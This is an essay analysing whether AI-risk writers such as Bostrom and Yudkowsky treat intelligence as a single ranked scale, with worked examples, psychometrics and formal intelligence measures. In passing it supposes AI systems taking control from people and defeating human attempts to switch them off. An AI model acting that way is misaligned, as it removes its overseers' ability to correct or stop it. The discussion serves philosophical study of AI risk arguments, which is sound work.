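# Do AI risk writers assume that intelligence is a single axis?

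## What does it mean to say that intelligence is a single axis?

Arguments about the long-term risks of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly share a simple core. At some point machines surpass human beings in intelligence. They may then improve their own design or that of their successors, in what the mathematician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. If their goals conflict with ours, as they may, the more intelligent party will probably get its way. The 2026 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* divides the argument into two steps, one from present AI to systems beyond human control and one from such systems to a serious chance of catastrophe, including human extinction. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace 2022) sets out the case as a chain of premises about what follows if people build "superhuman"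 systems, meaning systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human.

Critics object to the word "surpass" because it implies being further along something, and intelligence, they say, is many things. The technology writer Kevin Kelly called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept for this reason in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his blog The Technium. The 2020 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry puts the objection in mathematical terms. It says that the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom "seem to assume" that intelligence has one dimension and that intelligent agents are totally ordered. The 2026 version's section on superintelligence no longer includes that sentence. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) oppose what they call the "linear model", on which all intelligent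 beings have at least a rough place on one scale from less to more intelligent.

Some of the people criticized for treating intelligence as a single axis say that they don't. In the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer "No" to the question *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* and cite a paper by the computer scientist Ernest Davis as an example of the criticism. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI also stresses that no single scale allows a direct comparison of machine and human intelligence. Either the critics are attacking a position that hardly anyone holds, or the risk writers are disowning one that their arguments need. It is hard to tell which, because "single axis" can mean at least five different things.

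### Five claims under one name

The most demanding claim is that intelligence is a quantity like length, where differences have sizes that can be compared. A three-metre plank, for example, is two metres longer than a one-metre plank. If intelligence were such a quantity, it would make sense to ask whether the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee is wider than the gap between a chimpanzee and a physicist.

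An equation for the growth of intelligence requires more than a ranking of minds. Take the equation dI/dt = kI, in which a machine's intelligence I rises at a rate proportional to its present level and so grows exponentially. Chilson and Schwitzgebel rightly point out that intelligence cannot grow exponentially unless minds have an order along the vertical axis of the graph. But the order alone does not determine the shape of the curve. Suppose a machine scores 1, 2, 4 and 8 in four successive years, and a second examiner takes the base-2 logarithm of those scores and gets 0, 1, 2 and 3. Both examiners rank the four years in the same order, but the first has a graph of exponential growth and the second has a straight line, and the ranking gives no reason to prefer either graph.

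Without the distances, we are left with a total order, which means that for any two minds, either one is more intelligent or they are equal. (Strictly, a total order in mathematics does not allow two different items to tie, but the critics presumably mean a ranking that does.) The order must also be consistent, so that if X is above Y and Y is above Z, then X is above Z. This is harder to achieve than it sounds when the ranking combines many abilities. Suppose systems A, B and C score (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2) on three tests, and we rank each pair by which system wins more tests. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so no system ranks highest.

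Someone who gives up on a total order might still say that abilities correlate, meaning that systems that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. A rough ranking would then work most of the time and fail in unusual cases. Whether abilities correlate may depend on which population of minds is being considered.

Dominance is a relation between two systems in which one is at least as good as the other in every relevant ability and better in at least one. The computer scientist Ed Felten gives an example from baseball in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* (Princeton CITP), a reply to Kelly. Every major-league center fielder is far better than Felten at playing center field, because each of them beats him at running, throwing, hitting and every other skill the position takes. The comparison doesn't require deciding how much running is worth relative to throwing. *On the Impossibility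 of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), an April Fools' parody, makes a similar point by "proving" that no machine can be larger than a human, since height, weight and volume are different measures and "largeness" has no agreed one. A container ship is still larger than a person by any of these measures. A simple comparison such as "machines will be smarter than us" may require only dominance.

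The weakest claim is that a system passes a threshold in particular abilities, however badly it does other things. For example, a program that can break into a bank's computers endangers the bank even if it can't fold towels.

The five claims get progressively weaker, though a claim does not always imply the next one. A quantity implies a total order, but a total order does not show that abilities correlate, because anyone can produce one by weighting the abilities and adding up the scores. A correlation across a population also does not show that one particular member dominates another.

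Another form of the objection goes deeper than complaints about ranking. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes a spectrum between "intelligence realism" and "intelligence pluralism". Realists believe that all intelligence rests on one universal computational process, which science can discover and we can use to rank systems. Pluralists deny all of this and hold that comparing the intelligence of different kinds of system is impossible or meaningless. The paper uses navigation as an example. A desert ant finds its way home by tracking distance and direction, which works on featureless ground but would fail in a forest. A realist would say that ants and people solve the same path-planning problem in different ways, while a pluralist would say that the problem is the same only in the analyst's view,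 since ants and people are different agents in different surroundings.

If the pluralist is right about that, the dominance claim is also in doubt, because it requires abilities that both parties share. The threshold claim is less vulnerable. Oldenburg and colleagues themselves suggest that under pluralism the word "intelligence" stops being informative and other properties become more useful, including how dangerous a system is to other agents.

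### A worked example

Suppose, then, that some shared tests exist. Here are invented scores out of 100 for a human and two machines.

| | Planning | Spatial memory | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 70 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| Machine A | 60 | 90 | 70 | 100 |
| Machine B | 90 | 90 | 95 | 100 |

Each row is an ability profile, a list of scores with no total. The human scores higher than machine A on planning and language but lower on spatial memory and arithmetic. Without some weighting of these abilities, we can't compare the two overall, and even counting how many abilities each is better at gives a tie of two each.

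To pick a winner, someone has to weight the scores and add them into one number, an index. With equal weights, machine A beats the human by 80 to 52.5. With weights of 0.45 for planning, 0 for spatial memory, 0.5 for language and 0.05 for arithmetic, the human wins by 72.5 to 67. Neither choice is a mistake, and an employer who needs a negotiator might well use something like the second. The human also wins with other sets of weights. If the weights add up to 1, the human wins whenever six times the weight on spatial memory plus nine times the weight on arithmetic is less than 1.

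Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the general point by imagining a "Model X" that gives a system an intelligence level of 3.56. They argue that for any such model, there will be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. This is clearly true for the human and machine A.

Unlike Machine A, Machine B scores higher than the human on all four tests, so it wins under every weighting. The score is 93.75 to 52.5 with equal weights and 93 to 72.5 with the weights that put the human ahead of A. Any other index that goes up when all the scores go up will also put B above the human, and the same result would hold if each test gave only a ranking. One can therefore accept Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument about Models X and Y and still say that B is more capable than the human at these four things.

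The restriction to "these four things" matters. If we add a test of manual dexterity, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel list among the things AI systems find hard, and the human scores 80 and machine B scores 5, then neither dominates. If the other four tests share the remaining weight equally, the human comes out ahead of B once dexterity carries a little over 35 percent of the total. That is a lot of weight for one skill, though too little for a job in watch repair. A reader commenting on Felten's post raises the same worry, that we know the component skills of a center fielder but it isn't clear that we know those of intelligence. Anyone who claims dominance has to say which abilities are relevant and for what purpose.

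### The general factor in human test scores

There is some evidence for an axis among people. Those who do better than average on a test of verbal reasoning also tend to do better than average on numerical reasoning, and nearly every pair of mental tests shows the same pattern, which psychologists call the positive manifold. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* calls it one of the most replicated findings in psychology. Charles Spearman, who first described the pattern, summarised it with a single statistical quantity, the general factor or *g*. It typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the differences between people on a battery of tests, which is enough to rank people roughly but leaves about half of the variation unexplained.

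Researchers agree much less about what *g* measures. The usual interpretation, according to *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*, turns a statistic about a group into a general ability inside each person that drives performance on every test. But the same correlations could also arise if different tests draw on overlapping sets of small abilities, or if abilities help one another grow, an account called mutualism. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* compared the rival accounts in 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who began with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who began with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. Mutualism predicts both patterns, and it fitted the changes better than a single underlying factor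 did. One study of two abilities doesn't settle the question, but it does show that a strong correlation need not come from one common cause. After a century of work, there is still no consensus on where *g* comes from, and *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* says that it explains differences between individuals well but gives no clue to how the cognitive system is built.

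Whatever causes *g*, it is of little direct help in comparing people with machines, because a correlation measured in one population may not hold in another. If a schoolchild is brilliant at arithmetic, we have some reason to expect that she reads well too, but a pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than she is and cannot read at all. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that IQ tests at best track a wider capacity "in one species". Researchers have since reported general factors within several other species, but these don't provide a common scale either, because a factor drawn from differences among mice on mouse tests only ranks mice against other mice. Whether AI systems have their own general factor is a separate question that depends on how their benchmark scores correlate.

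### How to tell whether an argument needs the axis

Treating intelligence as a single axis is a necessary premise of an argument if the conclusion no longer follows once we replace the axis with an ability profile.

Someone might argue that AI systems double in intelligence every year and so, a decade after matching us, will be about a thousand times as intelligent as we are. This argument requires intelligence to be a single quantity, because a profile of separate abilities has no overall amount that could double. The speaker could instead name a particular measure, such as speed or the length of task a system can complete, but then the conclusion would only be about that measure. Someone else might argue that machines will become better than people at planning, persuasion and engineering, that a system with those advantages could take control away from us, and that it might have reason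 to. This second argument doesn't require any ranking of minds, so pointing out that intelligence has many dimensions doesn't refute it, though a critic could still dispute any of its premises.

The test applies to what an argument needs, which readers often confuse with what its author says or what an accompanying picture suggests. *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, a post in the newsletter *AGI Friday*, contains all three. Its picture shows a spectrum on which the whole human range, from "village idiot" to "supergenius", takes up a narrow band that AI might leap over. Because the picture shows distances, it suggests that intelligence is a quantity. The post calls the single dimension "just a simplification" for the sake of an analogy, and offers a definition close to dominance, on which AI has arrived when we can no longer find ways in which it is less capable than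 humans. It then asks whether humans really outdo chimpanzees in every way, concedes that they do not, and says that the argument never depended on it. The argument depends instead on a threshold claim, that humans can reshape the world to their will and that AI might acquire the same power.

Yudkowsky and Soares reach a similar position. They deny that intelligence is a scalar, and base their case on the "qualitative gap" between humans and chimpanzees and the possibility of another such gap above us. A critic might fairly complain that the argument has changed in both cases. But it is legitimate to argue from a threshold, and the objection to a single axis does not apply to that argument.

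Oldenburg and colleagues see a closer tie between the single-axis assumption and fear of superintelligence. They write that realist assumptions lead naturally to this fear, while pluralist ones direct attention to harms in particular domains, although they grant that many researchers worry about both. This may well describe how people arrive at their opinions, but it does not settle whether someone who rejected the single axis would also have to stop worrying about superintelligence.

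An argument can also pass the test but come out weaker. Its conclusion may still follow from its premises, but the premises are harder to establish. On a single axis, a machine that gets better at chess or translation is becoming more intelligent in general, so progress at any task is evidence of progress at all of them. With a profile of abilities instead, somebody has to show that the dangerous abilities in particular are improving, or that they tend to improve along with the ones we can already measure.

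## What does Bostrom's Superintelligence say about the dimensions of intelligence?

Critics often cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom as an example of single-axis thinking. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that machines may one day far exceed us intellectually, and that we would probably get only one chance to give them suitable goals. He writes in the preface that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves, and that our fate would depend in the same way on what the machines did.

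Bostrom describes intelligence in two ways in the preface (p. vii of the first edition). He credits the human brain with "some capabilities that the brains of other animals lack", which refers to particular abilities. A few lines later he attributes our success to a "modest advantage in general intelligence", which sounds more like a lead along a scale. On page 1 he returns to particular abilities, saying that humans are far better than other species at thinking abstractly, communicating complex thoughts and accumulating information over the generations. On page 3 he explains general intelligence as common sense together with an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across a wide range of domains. A reader could take any of these passages as shorthand for a set of abilities or as a description of one underlying quantity.

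### Passages that suggest a single axis

On pages 62 and 63, Bostrom comes closest to treating intelligence as a single axis. He asks how long the "takeoff" would last, meaning the time between the first machine with roughly human abilities and one that is radically superintelligent. He graphs the intellectual capability of the most advanced machine over time, with a horizontal line, the "human baseline", marking what a typical adult can do. In a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, he writes that the best AI system of the day is "far below the human baseline on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability". A later machine might roughly match that baseline. If it kept improving, it would match the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, and eventually reach "strong superintelligence", a level vastly greater than that.

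These milestones are heights on one vertical axis. The slope of the curve between them also depends on how someone scores the machine, as it did for the two examiners who graphed the same progress, one as an exponential and the other as a straight line. Bostrom says that the graph is schematic and that it leaves out some qualifications for now. But later in the chapter he writes equations for the growth of intelligence, and these rely more heavily on the vertical axis.

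The figure on page 70, "A less anthropomorphic scale?", shows a village idiot and Einstein close together on a line. Bostrom uses it to make a point about the size of a gap, so he treats intelligence as a quantity, at least in this figure. The question mark in the title might mean that he has some reservations about the whole idea of a scale, or he might only be asking whether this scale is less anthropomorphic than the usual one.

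Elsewhere, the suggestion of a single axis comes from a metaphor. On page 5 of the 2016 paperback, Bostrom compares AI progress to a train that probably won't stop at "Humanville Station" on its way to superhuman intelligence, which is only a short distance farther along the tracks. Stations on a railway line come in a fixed order. In a 2012 paper, quoted in the 2026 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes" and argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The word "axes" is weak evidence that he considers intelligence one-dimensional, because he applies it to final goals too, and nobody thinks that all possible goals lie on a line from making paperclips to curing malaria. "Level of intelligence" is better evidence, though people also speak of someone's level of health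 without assuming that health has only one dimension.

### Passages that keep abilities apart

On page 22, Bostrom reserves the word "superintelligence" for an intellect that does far better than human beings at cognitive work in "virtually all domains of interest". This definition compares the two one domain at a time, without adding up the results or mentioning a level of intelligence. It is close to dominance, but the margin has to be large, so a system that was slightly better than us at everything would dominate us without being superintelligent. The definition also allows exceptions, so a system that was far better at everything except judging wine would probably be superintelligent, even though it wouldn't dominate us. Bostrom also allows for superintelligence in a single domain, such as an "engineering superintelligence" that would vastly outperform the best human engineers, whatever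 its other abilities.

The definition does need a list of domains, so an argument from Chilson and Schwitzgebel has some force even against a writer who never mentions a scale. They argue that there is no non-arbitrary way to divide tasks into types, apart from the problem of weighting them. Suppose a machine is far better than us at everything except working with its hands. If manual skill is one domain out of fifty, the machine beats us in 98 percent of domains, which is presumably "virtually all". If we instead count surgery, knitting, carpentry and other manual skills separately, and there are fifty of them alongside the other forty-nine domains, it beats us in slightly under half. Bostrom could reply that manual skills aren't cognitive, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel include five-finger grasping among the capacities that require intelligence, along with vision and responding to emotional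 cues. He could also reply that the words "of interest" let us leave out whatever doesn't matter for the question at hand. The second reply seems better, but it leaves the definition incomplete until someone specifies the question.

Chapter 3 (pp. 52–61) covers the different strengths a superintelligence might have. Bostrom remarks that quite dissimilar systems could meet his definition of superintelligence, and he distinguishes three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice can't do at all, much as we can do things that other animals can't.

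*Superintelligence 5*, a post written for an online reading group on the book, compares speed, collective and quality superintelligence to a baker getting better by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. The three don't convert into one another at a fixed rate. Someone working at ten times the normal speed will find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel will be only a bit faster than one. It isn't obvious what it would mean for the quality of someone's thinking to be ten times higher.

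Bostrom then compares the three forms by their "direct reach" and "indirect reach". A system's direct reach covers the problems it can solve itself, and its indirect reach also covers those it could solve by first building something else. All three forms have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually create the other two. How their direct reaches compare depends on the task. Speed helps most with a long series of steps that must be done in order, and a collective does best when it can split the work into parts. Bostrom writes on page 58 that there may be no definite ordering of the three, although he thinks quality superintelligence would be the most capable in some vague sense. This is hard to reconcile with a belief that all minds are totally ordered, since a total order would definitely rank any two of them. Bostrom says only that there "may" be no ordering, but someone who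 took a total order for granted would have had no reason to raise the possibility.

On page 93, Bostrom imagines learning that a future AI will have an IQ of 6,455. He says we would have no idea what it could do. IQ scores are informative about people because we know roughly how they correlate with success at school and work, but we have no such knowledge about machines. The AI might even lack the general intelligence of an ordinary adult, since it might be a bundle of special-purpose programs that solve test questions and do little else. He says much the same about any future test that covers both humans and machines, because we couldn't infer from a superhuman score what a system could achieve in the world. So instead of using a score, he lists strategically important tasks and asks whether a system has the skills for each.

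In an endnote on page 273, Bostrom says that one could draw an ability profile as a surface in many dimensions. A simple version would be a map on which each place is a kind of task and the height of the ground shows how well a system does it. If one system's surface lies entirely above another's, the first system dominates the second. If the surfaces cross, each system is better at some tasks, and the two can't be ranked overall without weighting the tasks.

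### The charge against the book

In his 2020 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Vincent Müller claims that Kurzweil and Bostrom "seem to assume" a total order, and that neither discusses intelligence at any length. He gives no page reference for the first claim. The second is partly fair to Bostrom, who spends ten pages on the forms of superintelligence but has no chapter on what intelligence is, or on whether its component abilities tend to improve together. The claim about the total order is harder to defend. Pages 63 and 70 do give that impression, and Müller hedges with "seem", but he doesn't mention pages 58 and 93, which count against it.

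Müller dropped the sentence from the 2026 version without explanation, so we can't conclude that he retracted it. The section on superintelligence in the new Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites a different objection, from a 2022 paper by Müller and Michael Cannon, that the usual argument for catastrophe relies on two incompatible notions of intelligence. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that Bostrom switches between several conceptions of intelligence, only one of which is a single quantity. Readers of both sets of passages may find that objection more promising than the one about a total order.

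Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a more careful charge and quote the book. Their "linear model" requires only that we can rank intelligent beings roughly, and they conclude from page 63 that Bostrom compares machines with humans "in an approximate linear ordering". Their point about Models X and Y rests on a list of the choices that go into any single score: how to divide cognition into types of task, how much weight to give each type, and how to combine the results, perhaps with a formula that keeps a system's score low if it is hopeless at something important.

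Page 93 of Bostrom's book doesn't conflict with any of this. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, and say that this obviously doesn't establish human-level general intelligence. Bostrom gave the same warning twelve years earlier, but their paper doesn't mention it. The paper also doesn't mention his figure on page 70, which would have helped their case.

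### Do the quotations show a total order?

In a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote from page 52, Bostrom says that bats interpret sonar signals better than we do, that calculators are better at arithmetic, and that chess programs beat us at chess. These are facts about ability profiles. He doesn't say whether a bat is more intelligent than a calculator, which he would need to be able to do if he had a total order. His point is that none of them could "substitute for humans across the board". On page 62 he says that machine cognition is "vastly narrower" than ours, and narrowness depends on how many domains a system can handle. Kurzweil, whom Chilson and Schwitzgebel also quote, writes about breadth too when he predicts that narrow AI will "become less narrow" as its domains grow broader. We can describe a machine that gains new domains one by one as filling in an ability profile,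 without giving it a total score.

The phrase "on any reasonable metric" on page 63 is more revealing because it implies that there is more than one such metric. Bostrom claims that every sensible index would have put the AI systems of 2014 below a typical adult. Someone can claim this while believing that no index is the correct one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a claim of the same form when they write that chess machines and autonomous vehicles are "narrow in their abilities compared to us by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". If that doesn't commit them to a single true scale of narrowness, Bostrom's claim doesn't commit him to one of intelligence.

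The three milestones are also compatible with a world in which most minds are incomparable. Suppose we score one adult, all of humanity together and a strong superintelligence on engineering, persuasion and arithmetic, and get (4, 5, 1), (8, 9, 6) and (50, 50, 50). Each scores higher than the one before on all three skills. A calculator with scores of (0, 0, 40) is incomparable with the adult and with humanity, because it is better than both at arithmetic and worse at the other two skills. Adding it to the list doesn't change the order of the other three. Mathematicians call an ordered sequence like this a chain, and a collection can contain long chains even if most pairs of things in it are incomparable.

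Large groups are slow, but a reasonably well-organised one can leave a task to a single member, so it needn't do worse than that member would alone. Humanity as a whole can therefore still dominate a single adult. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from Target, an American chain of shops. An employee can try to stop the thief, which takes no longer than it would for a person defending their own gum.

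It is much harder to say how far humanity belongs above the adult on the graph. Commenters on the same post disagree about why a far larger population has not produced proportionally more scientific geniuses. One estimates that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and blames the way science is organised. Others think that earlier scientists had already made the easier discoveries. This disagreement doesn't change the order of the milestones, but it leaves the distance between them uncertain.

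The quotations show that Bostrom compares machines with a human baseline and thinks of progress as a path that passes certain marks in order. They don't show that he believes any two minds can be ranked. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's claim is better supported if they mean only that he assumes a rough ranking along the path that AI will follow. Even so, they seem to understand his definition of superintelligence well enough without a scale. They predict that AI will probably remain better than us at some things and worse at others, and they consider this much more likely than a system that outperforms us in virtually all intellectual tasks. They disagree with Bostrom about what will happen, which requires both sides to know what superintelligence would be.

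### The endnote and the graph

The endnote on page 273 is good evidence that Bostrom doesn't believe in a single axis, and a scholar who attributes an assumption to an author ought to check the notes. But the endnote does very little to answer the complaint that he leaves ordinary readers with a misleading picture, because it comes some two hundred pages after the graph. In the preface (p. viii), Bostrom directs readers who want "more of the nitty-gritty" to the endnotes, so other readers will reasonably skip them. He also says there that he has put his qualifications throughout the text, so they would not expect to find one this important at the back. Bostrom can still be defended without the endnote, because the passages on pages 58 and 93 are in the main text.

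If Bostrom's argument depends on intelligence being a single axis, a disclaimer anywhere in the book would not fix it. An author can sincerely deny that intelligence is one quantity and still reason as if it were, so we can't tell whether Bostrom does this just from his statements on the subject.

The reasoning does run into difficulty with the graph on page 63. A chain puts the milestones in order, but the curve also needs a height at every moment in between, including moments when the machine is better than us at some things and worse at others. Suppose a machine overtakes the typical adult at arithmetic in year 1, at writing in year 20, at planning in year 25 and at manual work in year 30, and by year 31 is far beyond all of humanity at all four. The takeoff lasts thirty years if parity means matching us at the first of these, but one year if it means matching us at all of them. Bostrom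 calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries and moderate if it takes months or years, so the same history would count as slow or moderate depending on how we weight the four abilities. He could avoid this by timing particular abilities, such as how long it takes to get from a machine that can do the work of an AI researcher to one that could defeat any human attempt to switch it off. That interval has a roughly definite length, and it is closer to what people want to know when they ask how much warning they would have.

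## What do the risk writers' definitions of intelligence commit them to?

The vertical axis of Bostrom's takeoff graph has no unit. Three definitions that AI risk writers have proposed or adopted might supply one. The most explicit is in *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), a paper about measuring machines rather than about their dangers. Shane Legg later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. In 2008, Yudkowsky proposed a measure in bits. In 2013, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a working definition that draws on both. Writers take on very different commitments depending on whether their definition gives every agent a number, only ranks some agents above others, or only describes a profile of abilities.

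### A formula for universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter look for what ten definitions by psychologists have in common and conclude that it is how well an agent can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Defining intelligence this way doesn't by itself commit anyone to a single scale. We could list how well an agent does in each environment without combining the results, and if two agents had different strengths, neither would rank above the other. The definition also doesn't specify which abilities produce success. Legg and Hutter regard intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning and planning, and allow that it could also come from capacities that people don't have.

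They then turn the sentence into an equation. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program or a person pressing buttons. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads, sees the result, and wins a dollar if it guessed correctly. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one, but if the coins are biased, an agent that learns from earlier tosses will win more. The agent's "universal intelligence" is

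Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) (upsilon of pi) is its score.
- μ is an environment, including the rule that decides when the agent gets a reward, so each environment comes with its own goal.
- Σ means that we add up the results for every environment in an infinite set. The set contains every environment whose probabilities a computer could in principle calculate, provided that the rewards never add up to more than 1.
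- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, the "reference machine".
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each additional bit of program halves it.

A string of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program can print it, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. Simple environments therefore count for most of the score. Legg and Hutter weight environments this way partly because infinitely many environments can't all have equal weight, and partly to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial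 also fits those four numbers and continues with 58, but the correct answer on an IQ test is 10.

This formula gives each agent one number by construction. That number is also a quantity, which is the most demanding of the five meanings of "single axis", because a rise from 0.2 to 0.4 adds as much weighted reward as a rise from 0.4 to 0.6. Legg and Hutter consider the single number an advantage, since it allows "direct comparisons between different agents on a single scale". But they also write that a good test should return "a scalar value, or perhaps a vector, depending on our view of intelligence". A vector would be a list of scores, so they knew they could use an ability profile and chose a single number instead.

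Changing the weights can reverse which of two agents scores higher. Suppose there are only two environments. Agent P's expected reward is 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, while agent Q's is 0.4 and 0.9. If the first environment has a one-bit program and the second a two-bit program, the weights are 0.5 and 0.25, and P scores higher, by 0.475 to 0.425. If we swap the weights without changing how either agent behaves, Q scores higher, by 0.55 to 0.275. P comes out ahead only if the first environment has more than 1.6 times the weight of the second.

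The formula gives some results for real systems that most people would accept. Legg and Hutter argue that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, would score very low, because it earns rewards in one fairly complex environment and fails in simple ones. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards would score higher. The highest score goes to AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier and that no computer could run.

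They are less sure how people would score. Much of the brain is specialised for handling information from human senses, and they wonder whether people would score very high compared with some machine-learning algorithms. If an algorithm from 2007 did outscore us, it would be more intelligent than we are by this definition, yet nobody would have needed to worry about it. So an argument from a high Υ to danger needs another premise that connects the score with what a system can do in our surroundings. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes a similar point about AIXI, noting that some agents do better than AIXI on Earth because they start out knowing a good deal about it, and that you wouldn't want to ride in a self-driving car controlled by AIXI.

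### The choice of reference machine

We can think of a reference machine as a programming language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, a program that describes the game might be one word long, while in other languages it would take pages. Chess would therefore have a much larger weight in the first language, and chess computers would score higher.

For many purposes the choice of language hardly matters, because translating a program from one language to another adds at most the length of the translator. Legg and Hutter point out that the weights on any two machines are therefore the same up to a constant factor. But the factor can be large. With a translator of only 10 bits, the weight of an environment can change by a factor of 1,024, and a much smaller change would reverse the order of P and Q. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that a different reference machine can change which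 of two agents is more intelligent. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines are simple, and they say that nobody has yet found an elegant solution.

Eight years later, Hutter and a co-author investigated how bad the problem could get. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, take any agent, AIXI included, and look at its first action. They describe an environment in which this action leads to a reward of 0 forever, while any other first action leads to the full reward forever. Then they choose the weights so that this environment gets 99.9 percent of the total, say, and all the others share the rest. The agent now scores at most 0.001, and any agent that begins differently scores at least 0.999. Since every other environment still has some weight, this counts as a legitimate version of the measure. (Leike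 and Hutter use a slightly wider class of environments than the 2007 paper, and they discount later rewards.)

For any agent that a computer could run, we can also choose weights that put its score as close to the maximum as we like. Leike and Hutter mention an agent that does nothing, which could be nearly the most intelligent agent under some weights. They conclude that intelligence in this sense is "entirely subjective".

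These are worst cases, and they don't show that switching between sensible reference machines changes the ratings of sensible agents. Leike and Hutter say that we should consider the machines in their proofs unnatural. But it is hard to say what a natural machine would be. Hibbard (2008) had already argued that the measure is biased unless we put some constraint on the machines. One attempt looked for a stable set of probabilities over all machines, based on how easily they can simulate one another, but no such set exists. Another idea is to admit only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) observes, this "just pushes the choice" to the standard machine.

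Anyone who wants to run a test has to choose a programming language in any case. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that a practical test isn't straightforward to build because the measure is only "asymptotically computable", meaning that a computer can get ever closer to the true score but never finish calculating it. A natural approach, which the 2007 paper had suggested, is to generate random programs in the chosen language, treat each as an environment, and weight the results by program length.

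Leike and Hutter also prove that over the full set of environments, no agent dominates any other, meaning that none does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. Dominance therefore can't replace weights as a way to rank agents. If one agent does better than another in some environment, the two must first act differently at some point, and we can always describe a second environment that leads both to that point and then rewards only the agent that did worse in the first. For example, a chess master would lose to a beginner in a tournament that paid players for resigning on move three if only the beginner was inclined to resign.

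So no machine, however capable, can be at least as good as us in every possible environment. This isn't a serious problem for a claim like Felten's about center fielders, which concerns only the skills that matter in baseball. But a risk writer who relies on dominance has to leave some environments out, as Bostrom does when he restricts his definition of superintelligence to domains "of interest".

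### Optimisation power in bits

Yudkowsky set out his own definition in three posts on consecutive days in October 2008. The first, *Measuring Optimization Power*, measures how small a target an agent hits. We rank the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences, count those at least as good as the one it achieved, and divide by the total number. The fraction is then expressed in bits, so an outcome in the best 1/1,024 of possibilities is worth 10 bits and one in the best millionth about 20. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* restates the idea with the example of an agent that gets the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, which is a quarter, so the agent exerted 2 bits of optimization.

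Yudkowsky defines bits of intelligence only relative to a preference ordering and a measure on the space of outcomes, so they are a less objective unit than they look. Suppose an agent arranges ten coins and wants as many heads as possible. If it gets ten heads, it has achieved the best of 1,024 arrangements, which is worth 10 bits. The same result would be worth 0 bits to an agent that wanted tails. If we instead treat the number of heads as the outcome and count each number equally, there are eleven possibilities, and ten heads is worth about 3.5 bits. Counting arrangements seems more natural for coins, but real situations often have infinitely many outcomes, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* notes that someone then has to choose a measure.

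Even within a single problem, more bits don't always go with more intelligence. A commenter called Toby made this objection under the third post, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*. He imagined a program that has to output ten million bits with no two neighbouring bits different. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. A program that has to output a pleasant song in the same number of bits has many more ways to succeed, so it scores fewer bits, although writing a song is much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first problem seems trivial only because we immediately see a short program that solves it, and that it would be the harder one for an agent trying strings at random. He thought we should build the human idea of an impressive solution out of optimisation power rather than expect the two to be the same.

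He made a similar concession in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, where he said that a count of bits in just any domain isn't what he means by intelligence. He defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Cross-domain" excludes a system like Deep Blue, which steers chess games very effectively and does nothing else. But neither post gives a rule for combining bits from different domains. Toby asked for an example of a score across several domains, and nobody gave one in the discussion under the post.

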